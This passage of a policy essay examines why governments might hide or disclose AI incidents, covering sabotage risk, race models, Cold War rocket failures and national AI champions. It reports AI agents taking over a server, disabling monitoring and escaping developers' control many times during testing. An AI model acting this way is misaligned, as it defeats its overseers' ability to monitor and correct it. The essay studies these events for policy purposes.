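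Sabotage short of open war is more plausible. The main question is whether it would work. Delaney notes that a determined state could continue its project by spreading training across many sites or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would slow it down. They are probably right that such projects are vulnerable for now. But destroying computers does not destroy every copy of a model's weights or what its developers have learned, so an attack is more likely to delay a project than to end it.

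A company that strengthens its defences after an accident could take away a rival's milder ways of stopping its project, such as hacking. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that if AI projects become very hard to hack, a state that wants to stop one will have only physical attack left, which would be dangerously unstable. The company would still have good reason to strengthen its defences, since weak ones would also let in thieves.

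*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals have less to gain from one. A government that could recover quickly from sabotage would also be freer to admit its accidents.

### An admission with a shutdown

A government that reports an accident can also announce that it has stopped the project responsible. This addresses a rival's fears that the project will bring its owner closer to dominance and that it will cause more accidents. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues more generally that the United States could make preventive war less likely by showing that it will not acquire the means to overpower its rivals. Making rivals somewhat more confident of this may be enough to convince them that war isn't worth the risk. Mazarr, in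 *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war.

A shutdown is hard to make credible because a company can restart a model as easily as it stopped it. OpenAI, for example, resumed testing two days after discovering that its agents had taken over a server in July. A rival could watch a data centre's power use for signs of a restart, but the company might have moved the work elsewhere. Delaney doubts that any commitment the United States made before gaining a dominant position would still bind it afterwards, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. One suggestion in Delaney's essay is to train AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build systems without that safeguard. The United States might not want to limit itself so strictly, and a rival would need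 some way to verify the safeguard.

A government has less reason to admit an accident if rivals respond to every admission by demanding a permanent halt. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND critique of MAIM by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, points out that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A government facing that choice might as well continue in secret and hope to avoid attack. A request to temporarily pause only the system that escaped would be much easier to accept.

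For most accidents, fear of a missile strike is a weak reason to stay silent, and fear of digital sabotage is a moderate reason to withhold technical details until the company has repaired its defences. Fear of attack is most reasonable when the accident would reveal that AI systems are rapidly improving themselves and the government does not intend to stop them. Even then, silence protects the project only if the accident stays secret. A rival that learns of it from its own spies will get the alarming news without any promise of a shutdown, and will know that the government tried to hide it.

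## Would admitting an incident cost a state its position in the AI race?

A government that expects no attack may still stay silent about an AI incident because it fears falling behind. A state's position in the AI race is the gap between its best AI systems and its rival's, usually expressed in months. Disclosure shrinks a lead only if it slows the reporting state more than it slows the rival. Nobody has measured such a loss for any state, so the evidence is indirect and comes from officials' statements, mathematical models of races, a laboratory experiment, and the experience of American companies in 2026.

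### What the two governments fear

American officials say the United States must win the AI race. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the lead over China "of utmost importance" and said the government did not want to stifle innovation, Lawder reported. A month later he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the US–China alert channel later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

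Taken literally, Bessent's September remark would justify hiding almost any incident, because even a small chance of losing the race would outweigh any benefit of disclosure. But the administration agreed to the alert channel the same month, so it has not acted as if it believed this.

Chinese commentators have a different worry, that Washington will use safety as a reason to hold China back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July Xi called for AI to stay under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) makes a milder version of the complaint. Xiao,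 deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls against Chinese AI.

An American official deciding whether to report an accident would worry mainly about restrictions at home, while a Chinese official would worry more about what the US government might do with the report.

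### How disclosure could cost a lead

A domestic pause would set a state back most directly. If a government stopped its companies from training new models for three months while the rival carried on, the state would lose up to three months. New regulation could also slow companies down without stopping them. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that in October 2026 the Trump administration accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems, and that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. A rule like this takes up staff time but probably slows progress only a little. Restrictions on data centres would slow it more. American state lawmakers are already proposing them at a record pace because of electricity prices, water use and noise, and a serious accident would give them another reason.

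China is more exposed to export controls, because its companies still want American chips. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. If Beijing admitted that a Chinese model had escaped, American opponents of these sales could argue that China was too careless to have the chips. But Washington considers restrictions even without an accident. Xiao notes that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model came surprisingly close to the best American ones. If restrictions are coming anyway, China has less to lose by admitting an accident.

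Foreign customers may also leave. The technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. Lost sales leave a company with less money to develop its next model. However, a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic hurts OpenAI without changing the position of the United States. The state loses only if customers switch to another country's companies or stop buying AI, which is more likely if they think all of its companies have the same problem.

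Finally, the rival might speed up. The report could reveal useful technical knowledge, or the rival could see a chance to overtake while the reporting state is busy with repairs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence of how people behave in this position. In the experiment, 338 people played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe development and advance one step, or choose Unsafe development, advance one and a half steps and earn more money. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose Unsafe more often if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

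If governments behave the same way, reporting an accident could lead a rival to take more risks, because the report shows that the other side has been taking them. A reporting state that fell behind might also take more risks. But the experiment only weakly supports either prediction. The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They looked for the other effects only afterwards, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only some of their calculations. The players were also risking only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could harm both sides.

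### When disclosure would cost little or nothing

Much of the damage from an accident happens whether or not the government discloses it. If a company needs two months to repair a flaw in how it trains its models, the state loses those two months either way. Disclosure is responsible only for the damage it adds to that.

If the rival's models have the same flaw, disclosure could leave the reporting state better off than silence would. Suppose the United States finds such a flaw, spends two months on repairs and says nothing. China carries on and gains two months, unless it has an accident. If the United States warns China and China also stops for two months, the gap stays the same. The warning helps only if China believes it. A Chinese official who suspects that safety talks are a form of containment might see it as a trick to slow Chinese companies, so the United States would have to provide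 evidence that Chinese engineers could test for themselves.

A rival might also slow down if the accident convinces it that the technology is more dangerous than it had thought. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns until companies had agreed on shared safety standards. These statements come from people at American companies, so they are much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

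How much a state would lose by admitting an incident also depends on why it is ahead. If it has more advanced chips and better researchers, it will still have them after an announcement, and a company that halts one risky project can use its chips for another. A lead is easier to lose if it depends on a single secret method, or on chips from abroad, since the supplier can cut them off.

### A worked case

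Suppose that a state would lose three months of its lead by disclosing an incident. By hiding it, the state would lose nothing if the secret held, but five months if it came out, because foreign governments and customers would punish the deception as well as the accident. If p is the probability of exposure, the state would lose an average of 5p months by hiding the incident. This is less than the loss from disclosure only if 5p < 3, or if exposure is less than 60% likely.

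More generally, let D be the months lost by disclosing, E the months lost if a hidden incident comes out, and H the months lost if it stays hidden. Then concealment costs less on average if

p < (D − H) / (E − H)

as long as E is greater than both D and H. The months here are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

| Assumption | D | E | H | Concealment pays if the chance of exposure is |
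|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 | 5 | 0 | below 60% |
| The rival also loses two months once it learns of the flaw | 1 | 3 | 0 | below 33% |
| Exposure leads to long foreign bans | 3 | 12 | 0 | below 25% |
| Without outside help, repairs take a month longer | 3 | 5 | 1 | below 50% |
| Nobody punishes the deception | 3 | 3 | 0 | anything short of certainty |

The last row helps explain why a government might risk hiding an accident. If it expects to be treated the same whether it reports an accident or is caught hiding one, it loses nothing by waiting to see whether anyone finds out.

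The chance of exposure grows with time. If a secret has a 5% chance of coming out each month, the chance that it has come out is 46% after a year and just over 60% after 18 months. Concealment will therefore be much more attractive to a government that needs to hide an incident for only a few months, until it has a better model or has finished its repairs, than to one that must hide it for years.

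These calculations treat every lost month as equally bad, but officials may care mostly about staying ahead. If the state in the original case leads by four months, disclosure leaves it one month ahead, while exposure would put it one month behind, so it should disclose no matter how unlikely exposure is. If it leads by only two months, disclosure puts it behind, and it can stay ahead only by keeping the secret. A government with a narrow lead therefore has the strongest reason to hide an incident. That may describe the United States, given how close Kimi K3 came.

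This reasoning leaves out the people a warning could protect and the value of foreign help. A government that considered both would hide an incident only if the chance of exposure were much lower.

### What models of technology races predict

Economists and political scientists have studied a related question: whether a race becomes more dangerous when the competitors know more about each other.

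*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

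If all teams' capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams (or at 1, if Δ is larger than e). At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety far enough to win. A close race is therefore very dangerous when everyone knows it is close. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and has a 75% chance of causing a disaster.

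For two completely hostile teams and a μ of 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. More knowledge can also lower the risk. If μ and the enmity are both 0.5, the risk falls from 78% when each team knows only its own capability to 67% when both capabilities are public.

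Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply a similar model to two states and add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one state's k is higher by 0.1, it has a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and an 88% chance when m is 20. In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races (m above about 6 in the main example). In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

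Two Cold War cases illustrate this. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had and offered no proof. The United States believed it was far behind and built its own missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible openness might have prevented that race. In the other case, learning a rival's true position sped up a race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Washington that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up its work and launched its own satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

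On this reasoning, an incident report would be most dangerous between close rivals who think a small lead decides everything. The United States and China may fit that description, if Bessent means what he says. A report about a powerful unreleased model would then be riskier than one about a model already on sale.

The two models also provide less support for silence than they might seem to. They measure the risk of disaster, not whether a state that discloses an incident loses its lead. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, so openness makes its victory more dangerous but does not prevent it. Neither model lets competitors choose what to reveal, a possibility Emery-Xu and colleagues leave for later research. In both models, competitors also know from the start how much danger comes with a given level of safety,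 while a real accident might show them that they had underestimated it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how a greater danger could lead both sides to stop. They model two companies whose progress brings profits but also risks ending the industry, and note that the model may also apply to states. Each company weighs the profit from going further against the added risk. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 2% if its rival stood still. The company would continue if that month carried a 1% risk of disaster, but at 3% it would rather stop, provided that its rival stopped too. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the risk, but if an accident convinced both that it was 3% rather than 1%, the same logic would give them a reason to stop together.

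Whether they do stop depends on how quickly each can see what the other is doing. Both companies may race until disaster strikes if news of a halt travels too slowly, or if they have too little trust that the other is rational. When they have moderate trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. A government that reports an accident and pauses its project would therefore keep more of its lead if the rival could promptly check the pause. Such checks are still difficult between the United States and China.

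### The companies that disclosed in 2026

The American companies that admitted serious incidents in 2026 did not lose their technical lead. In early December OpenAI and Anthropic still had the strongest public models in the world.

OpenAI and Anthropic did face legal trouble. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of both companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent each company a subpoena of more than 50 pages. It wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, and planned to make senior executives testify, Curi reported.

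State officials had said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but on 16 November California sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and of misleading the public about its precautions. The state wants a court to order changes and to take any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Other ways of counting could produce a far larger sum. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models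 would probably slow the company down more than the penalties would.

The suit gives companies reasons both to disclose and to stay silent. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's own admission that its agents had disabled monitoring. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A competitor could conclude that it is safer to publish less. But Bonta also criticized OpenAI for what it had not published. The company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint accuses it of stonewalling and says the known attacks may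 be "the tip of the iceberg". In the terms of the worked case, OpenAI is incurring some of D for the incidents it announced and some of E for those it did not.

The companies' experience doesn't show what would happen to a state that admitted an incident. They may have kept their lead because their incidents were mild, or because they have so many chips and researchers. Nobody knows how they would have done if they had said nothing, and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack that Hugging Face had already announced and was investigating. The lawsuit and the federal investigation are also unfinished, so the most serious consequences may still be to come.

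Admitting an incident would also affect states differently from companies. OpenAI's strongest competitor is American, so a court order that slowed OpenAI might move customers and staff to Anthropic and leave the US lead almost unchanged. A confidential notification to another government would not have to reach customers or state prosecutors. However, Washington could respond to a Chinese disclosure by cutting China off from advanced chips, which no foreign government did to the United States after the 2026 disclosures.

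There is little Chinese evidence to compare with the American record. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that only five of China's ten leading AI developers published safety test results with any model over the past year. Beijing could probably prevent a lawsuit like California's, and it has more power to limit public anger at home. But it has much less control over Washington's export policy, so a Chinese government worried about its position in the race would have more reason to hide an accident from the United States than from its own public.

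## Do governments hide failures in technology races to protect national prestige?

National prestige is the belief, among other states and a country's own people, that the country is capable and powerful. The belief is useful even when it is wrong. Allies are more likely to stay with a government they expect to win, foreign customers buy technology they think works, and citizens tolerate rulers who seem competent. A government may therefore hide a failure even if disclosing it would teach its rivals nothing. The best evidence on whether governments do this comes from the history of rockets.

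### Why governments pay for prestige

Sociologists call prestige a form of symbolic capital. An achievement brings prestige if people at the time regard it as a sign of greatness. In the early fifteenth century, the Yongle emperor of China, who had taken the throne from his nephew, sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa. The voyages made little economic or military sense, but as many as 48 foreign states acknowledged his superiority, which helped him look like a rightful ruler. His successors, who had inherited the throne legitimately, soon ended the voyages.

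Even a democracy, the United States, hid evidence that it was losing prestige in the space race. By the late 1950s, success in space had become the sign of national greatness. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in orbit in April 1961. That October, the US Information Agency reported on polls asking western Europeans who was ahead in space. In Britain, 78% said the Soviet Union and 7% the United States, and in France, 80% and 2%. President Kennedy's administration feared that falling confidence in the West could push allies such as Italy towards neutrality. The agency sent the results only to the White House and two other agencies because of their "obvious political combustibility".

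Kennedy responded to Soviet successes in space with the Apollo programme to land people on the Moon. In May 1961 the head of NASA, James Webb, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed four reasons for space projects: science, commerce, military value and prestige. They thought the United States was behind only in prestige. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and that only the hope of beating the Soviets justified the expense. He complained that Stanford supposedly had the best particle accelerator in the world, but nobody knew anything about it. Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 prices, more than four times as much as the wartime atomic bomb programme. A government willing to spend that much on prestige might well also lie to protect it.

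### Two Soviet secrets

On 24 October 1960 a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, had hoped to launch it before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, and technicians were still working on the fuelled missile. About 250 people were nearby when an engine ignited too early, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Nedelin was among the dead. A state commission in 1994 put the toll at 78, while other official records suggest 92.

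Two days later Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' relatives to tell the same story. The secrecy also hindered the rescue, because officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors until doctors had repeatedly demanded to know.

The cover story soon failed abroad. An American satellite photographed the damaged pad in November, according to The Space Review, and on 8 December an Italian news agency reported that about 100 people had died in a rocket explosion. The official Soviet media published their first account of the disaster in April 1989, blaming it on the race to catch up with the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*.

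Soviet engineers learned from the explosion even though it was hidden from the public. A secret inquiry found the design fault, and an R-16 flew successfully just over three months after the disaster. But the case is weak evidence about prestige, because the R-16 was a weapon. Soviet leaders had been exaggerating their missile strength, so they also had a military reason to hide the explosion.

The failure of the N1 Moon rocket is better evidence. The N1 was the first Soviet rocket whose main purpose was not to carry weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990). The Soviet leadership secretly approved a Moon landing in 1964, but all four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its pad on 3 July 1969, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed.

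The Soviet government claimed that it had never tried to send anyone to the Moon, and the newspaper Pravda mocked the United States for winning a race with itself (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Secret at Complex J*, 2004). Many prominent Americans believed the denial. In 1974, the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite told viewers that the Russians had never been in the race (Little, *The Soviet Response to the Moon Landing?*, 2019). The Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov later explained that secrecy was at first meant to stop others from overtaking the Soviet programme, and that it continued after the Americans did so "so that no one knew that we had been overtaken".

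The denial lasted until 1989, when visiting American engineers came across a Soviet lunar lander in a Moscow teaching laboratory. But it never fooled the American government for long. Satellites photographed an N1 on its pad in December 1967. American intelligence missed the first launch, in February 1969. The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 1)* reports that the NSA had expected a launch that month and concluded that the Soviets had cancelled it. But that August, an analyst saw the wreckage of the July explosion in satellite photographs, and the CIA prepared to brief President Nixon.

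Washington did not publicise what it had found, perhaps to avoid revealing how much its satellites could see. A government can thus keep its prestige at home and abroad even after its main rival discovers the failure, as long as the rival has its own reasons for silence. It cannot rely on that silence, however. American officials sometimes publicised Soviet failures as propaganda, and The Space Review cites a 1983 rocket explosion that nearly killed two cosmonauts as an example.

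Concern for prestige may also have helped to end the N1 programme. By 1974 the project had cost between three and four and a half billion roubles, and its engineers had two much improved rockets ready to test. But a landing so long after Apollo would have brought little glory and confirmed that an inferior Soviet programme had existed all along. Vasily Mishin, who had run the project, later blamed its failure on excessive secrecy and on leaders who cared more about prestige than science. He had lost his job over the N1, so he had reason to blame others. The programme also suffered from technical faults and bitter feuds between designers.

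### Two failures in public

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA announced the deaths that night and published its investigation in April, and both houses of Congress held hearings. But when Senator Walter Mondale asked at a hearing about a 1965 review that criticized the spacecraft's builder, NASA's leaders did not at first acknowledge it.

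The first Apollo crew did not fly until October 1968, mainly because NASA had to redesign the spacecraft after the Apollo 1 fire. It would have had to do this even if it had kept the fire secret. The Soviet leadership gave its own lunar programme final approval shortly after the fire, when Apollo seemed to be in serious trouble, but there is no evidence that the fire persuaded it to do so. Americans walked on the Moon within two and a half years of the fire, and any damage to American prestige was hard to see.

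China's best-known launch failure was public from the start. On 15 February 1996 the first Long March 3B rocket, carrying the American-built communications satellite Intelsat 708, veered off course two seconds after liftoff from Xichang and crashed 20 seconds later. State television was broadcasting the launch live, and American engineers were at the site. The official news agency, Xinhua, reported the failure the same day but mentioned no deaths. On 2 March it reported six dead and 57 injured. Three weeks later an Israeli television channel showed smuggled video of flattened houses, and Western media speculated that as many as 500 people had died, according to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*.

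The official figure of six deaths may have been roughly right. In *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, Chen argues that the nearest large village probably had no more than 1,000 residents and could hardly have kept growing if 500 of them had died. No good evidence of heavy casualties had appeared online in 17 years, either. Chen could not confirm the official figure but considers hundreds of deaths very unlikely. Many people in the West disbelieved the official account partly because the Chinese space programme had been so secretive before. A government that has hidden earlier failures may be disbelieved even when it tells the truth about a later one.

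China was more open about the cause of the crash. Insurers pressed it to set up an independent review before the next launch, according to the US House Select Committee's *Commercial Space Insurance*. China accepted a panel of six American, German and British experts. The panel identified a different fault from the one Chinese investigators had found, and no Long March mission failed again until 2011.

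But two years after the crash, a congressional inquiry accused China of using the investigation to acquire sensitive technology. The United States tightened its export controls, and China withdrew from the commercial launch market. The foreign experts may have made the rocket safer, but their involvement probably hurt China more than news of the crash did. A government that asked foreign engineers to examine a failed AI system could face similar accusations.

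### What made a failure hard to hide

The Soviet government hid one cosmonaut's death but admitted another's. Valentin Bondarenko died after a fire in a pressure chamber in March 1961, three weeks before the first human spaceflight, and the government kept his death secret until the 1980s. Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967 when his spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth. The government announced his death within a day and held a state funeral.

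| Failure | Had the government announced the project or flight? | Outside witnesses | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedelin disaster, 1960 | No | None at the site | 1989 |
| Bondarenko's death, 1961 | No | None | 1980s |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Yes | Private contractors | Same day |
| Komarov's death, 1967 | Yes, once the flight was under way | People following the flight abroad | Within a day |
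| N1 launches, 1969–72 | No | American satellites, for some of the failures | 1989 |
| Intelsat 708, 1996 | Yes, on live television | Foreign engineers and a television audience | Same day, but the deaths two weeks later |

In all three cases of prompt admission, the government had already told the public about the project or flight, so it could not easily deny a failure when people were waiting to hear how the mission had gone. A free press cannot explain the whole pattern, since neither the Soviet Union in 1967 nor China in 1996 had one. Press freedom seems to matter more for what comes out later. American senators were asking about the 1965 review within weeks of the Apollo 1 fire, but no official named any of the people who died at Xichang until 2012.

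A government can hide a failure more easily if it hasn't announced what it is attempting. Kennedy publicly promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade, so the United States could not have pretended that it wasn't trying. According to PBS, the Soviet Union usually announced its space missions only after they had succeeded, which let it hide many mistakes. But announcing a goal also makes public failure more damaging, so a government has more reason to hide a failure even though hiding it is harder.

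These six cases cannot show how often governments hide failures, since they are on the list only because people found out about them. The three long-hidden Soviet failures became public in the 1980s, mostly as the Soviet system opened up, and a government that never opened up might still be keeping similar secrets. Public announcements and outside witnesses also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

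### Would an AI failure be like the N1 or Intelsat 708?

Governments now compete for prestige in AI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) reports that such language now dominates many American policy discussions. China's return to the top of the supercomputer rankings in 2026 suggests that Beijing also wants the world to see its achievements.

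Most frontier models resemble Intelsat 708 more than the N1. Private companies build them, foreigners use them and outside researchers test them, so no government could deny that they exist. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, so foreign researchers can look for dangerous flaws on their own computers. Even if a government persuades a company to stay silent about an accident involving a released model, there will often be other witnesses whom the government does not control.

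An unreleased model, or one built in secret for the armed forces, is more like the N1. If the public doesn't know about the project, the government can deny that it exists rather than explain a failure. Foreign intelligence services might still find out, but the N1 case suggests they may not tell anyone.

An AI accident may also harm prestige less than a failed rocket. A rocket that explodes suggests that the country cannot build one that works, but an AI agent that escapes and breaks into foreign companies shows that its developer can build a powerful system, even if it cannot control it. A rival might be impressed as well as alarmed. Foreign customers and allies that rely on the developer's models would probably be more worried than impressed, and the customers' reaction could give the government a commercial reason to hide the accident. A theft of model weights is more clearly embarrassing,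 because it suggests that the country cannot protect its most valuable technology.

### Candour as a source of prestige

A government can also seek admiration for being responsible, partly by admitting accidents. This should appeal most to a state that is behind, since it has more to gain from changing what people admire. After the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon, its propagandists tried something similar. They praised robotic probes for not risking human lives, and Radio Moscow told listeners in Africa, Asia and Latin America that Apollo was squandering wealth looted from poor countries.

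Some Chinese scholars already describe cooperation on AI risks as a sign of responsible leadership. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that early joint steps by China and the United States would reflect major powers' responsibility "to lead by example". In the same collection, Xiao Qian argues that the real question is whether the two countries can act responsibly enough to keep AI risks from becoming crises, not simply who leads in AI. But both are scholars, not officials, and they recommend cooperation, which is much easier than admitting an accident.

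China and the United States both published AI plans in July 2025, but neither plan committed its government to telling other states about its own accidents. China's plan, which covered global AI governance, called for countries to share information about threats to AI safety. The American plan proposed better responses to AI incidents, but mainly at home.

There is little evidence that candour improves a country's reputation. Chen writes that China has earned more respect abroad whenever it has been open about dark parts of its past, but offers no measurements, and it is easier to be open about an old disaster than a recent one. Apollo 1 suggests that an admission does little lasting harm if the country goes on to succeed. A government would probably earn the most respect by announcing an accident before anyone else does and showing that the problem is under control. If it waits until a foreign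 victim has published the evidence, it will get little credit for confirming the accident.

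## Would a government stay silent to protect its leading AI companies?

A national champion is a company whose success a government treats as a national interest. If such a company has an accident, the government may hide it to protect the company's sales, share price or contracts, even if the news would do little harm to the country's prestige. There is no public evidence that any government has done this for an AI company. But governments have growing stakes in their AI developers, and a champion's home regulator can be among the last to act, as the US regulator was in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

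### How a company's failure becomes a state's problem

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and its filings show how much money depends on one developer. An amendment on 10 November listed $900.9 billion in future purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate it would earn about $68 billion a year, so it needs further growth or investors' money to pay its suppliers. If an accident drove customers away, the losses could spread to the cloud companies, data centre builders and lenders that expect those payments.

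Ordinary savers are becoming exposed too. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026) explains that index funds will eventually bring the company's shares into 401(k) plans, the workplace accounts in which many Americans save for retirement. On the first day of trading, the price rose to $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and then fell to about $95 by early afternoon, erasing roughly $350 billion of market value even though there had been no accident.

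A government that fears a market fall has more reason to avoid a public announcement than a confidential notification to another state, which would not affect share prices unless it leaked. But the receiving government might leak it, or its investment funds might quietly sell their shares in the companies.

A government might also have to pay for the damage. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims would then probably turn to the government for compensation, and foreign victims could use its admission of the incident as evidence for their claims.

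Armed forces use the same companies' models. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since their dispute in February. The department also said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. This suggests the military had depended on Anthropic considerably but could reduce that dependence within months. Until its military has switched, a government that reported a flaw in a model its armed forces were using would reveal a military weakness to a rival.

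Officials also rely on the company for the facts, and the company may not have them all. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it could lose track of its own operations as its Claude models do more of its programming and research. A government may pass on a company's mistaken reassurance without meaning to hide anything.

### Washington and the American developers

The US government helps its AI companies sell abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program, which offers diplomatic and financial support for packages of American chips, models and software. If an American model turned out to be faulty, the governments Washington would most need to warn could be the ones it is persuading to buy it.

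Foreign buyers already have a reason to hesitate before relying on American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the June 2026 restrictions on two of Anthropic's models cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. They advise countries without frontier developers to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a hedge. If the US admitted that a model had escaped, those countries would have another reason to choose other suppliers.

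However, some incidents might help a company's sales. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that developers promote their models partly by announcing how dangerous they are. A government could therefore report that a model had proved unexpectedly capable without hurting the company's sales. Stolen model weights or a loss of control would be harder to use as marketing.

### Beijing and the Chinese developers

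The Chinese government both regulates and invests in some of the country's AI companies. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China states that leading Chinese developers keep operating at a heavy loss with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The two American committees want to restrict Chinese models, so they had reason to emphasise these ties. They also cite an instruction from China's State Council, its cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". News that an open-weight Chinese model was dangerous would damage that policy as well as the model's developer.

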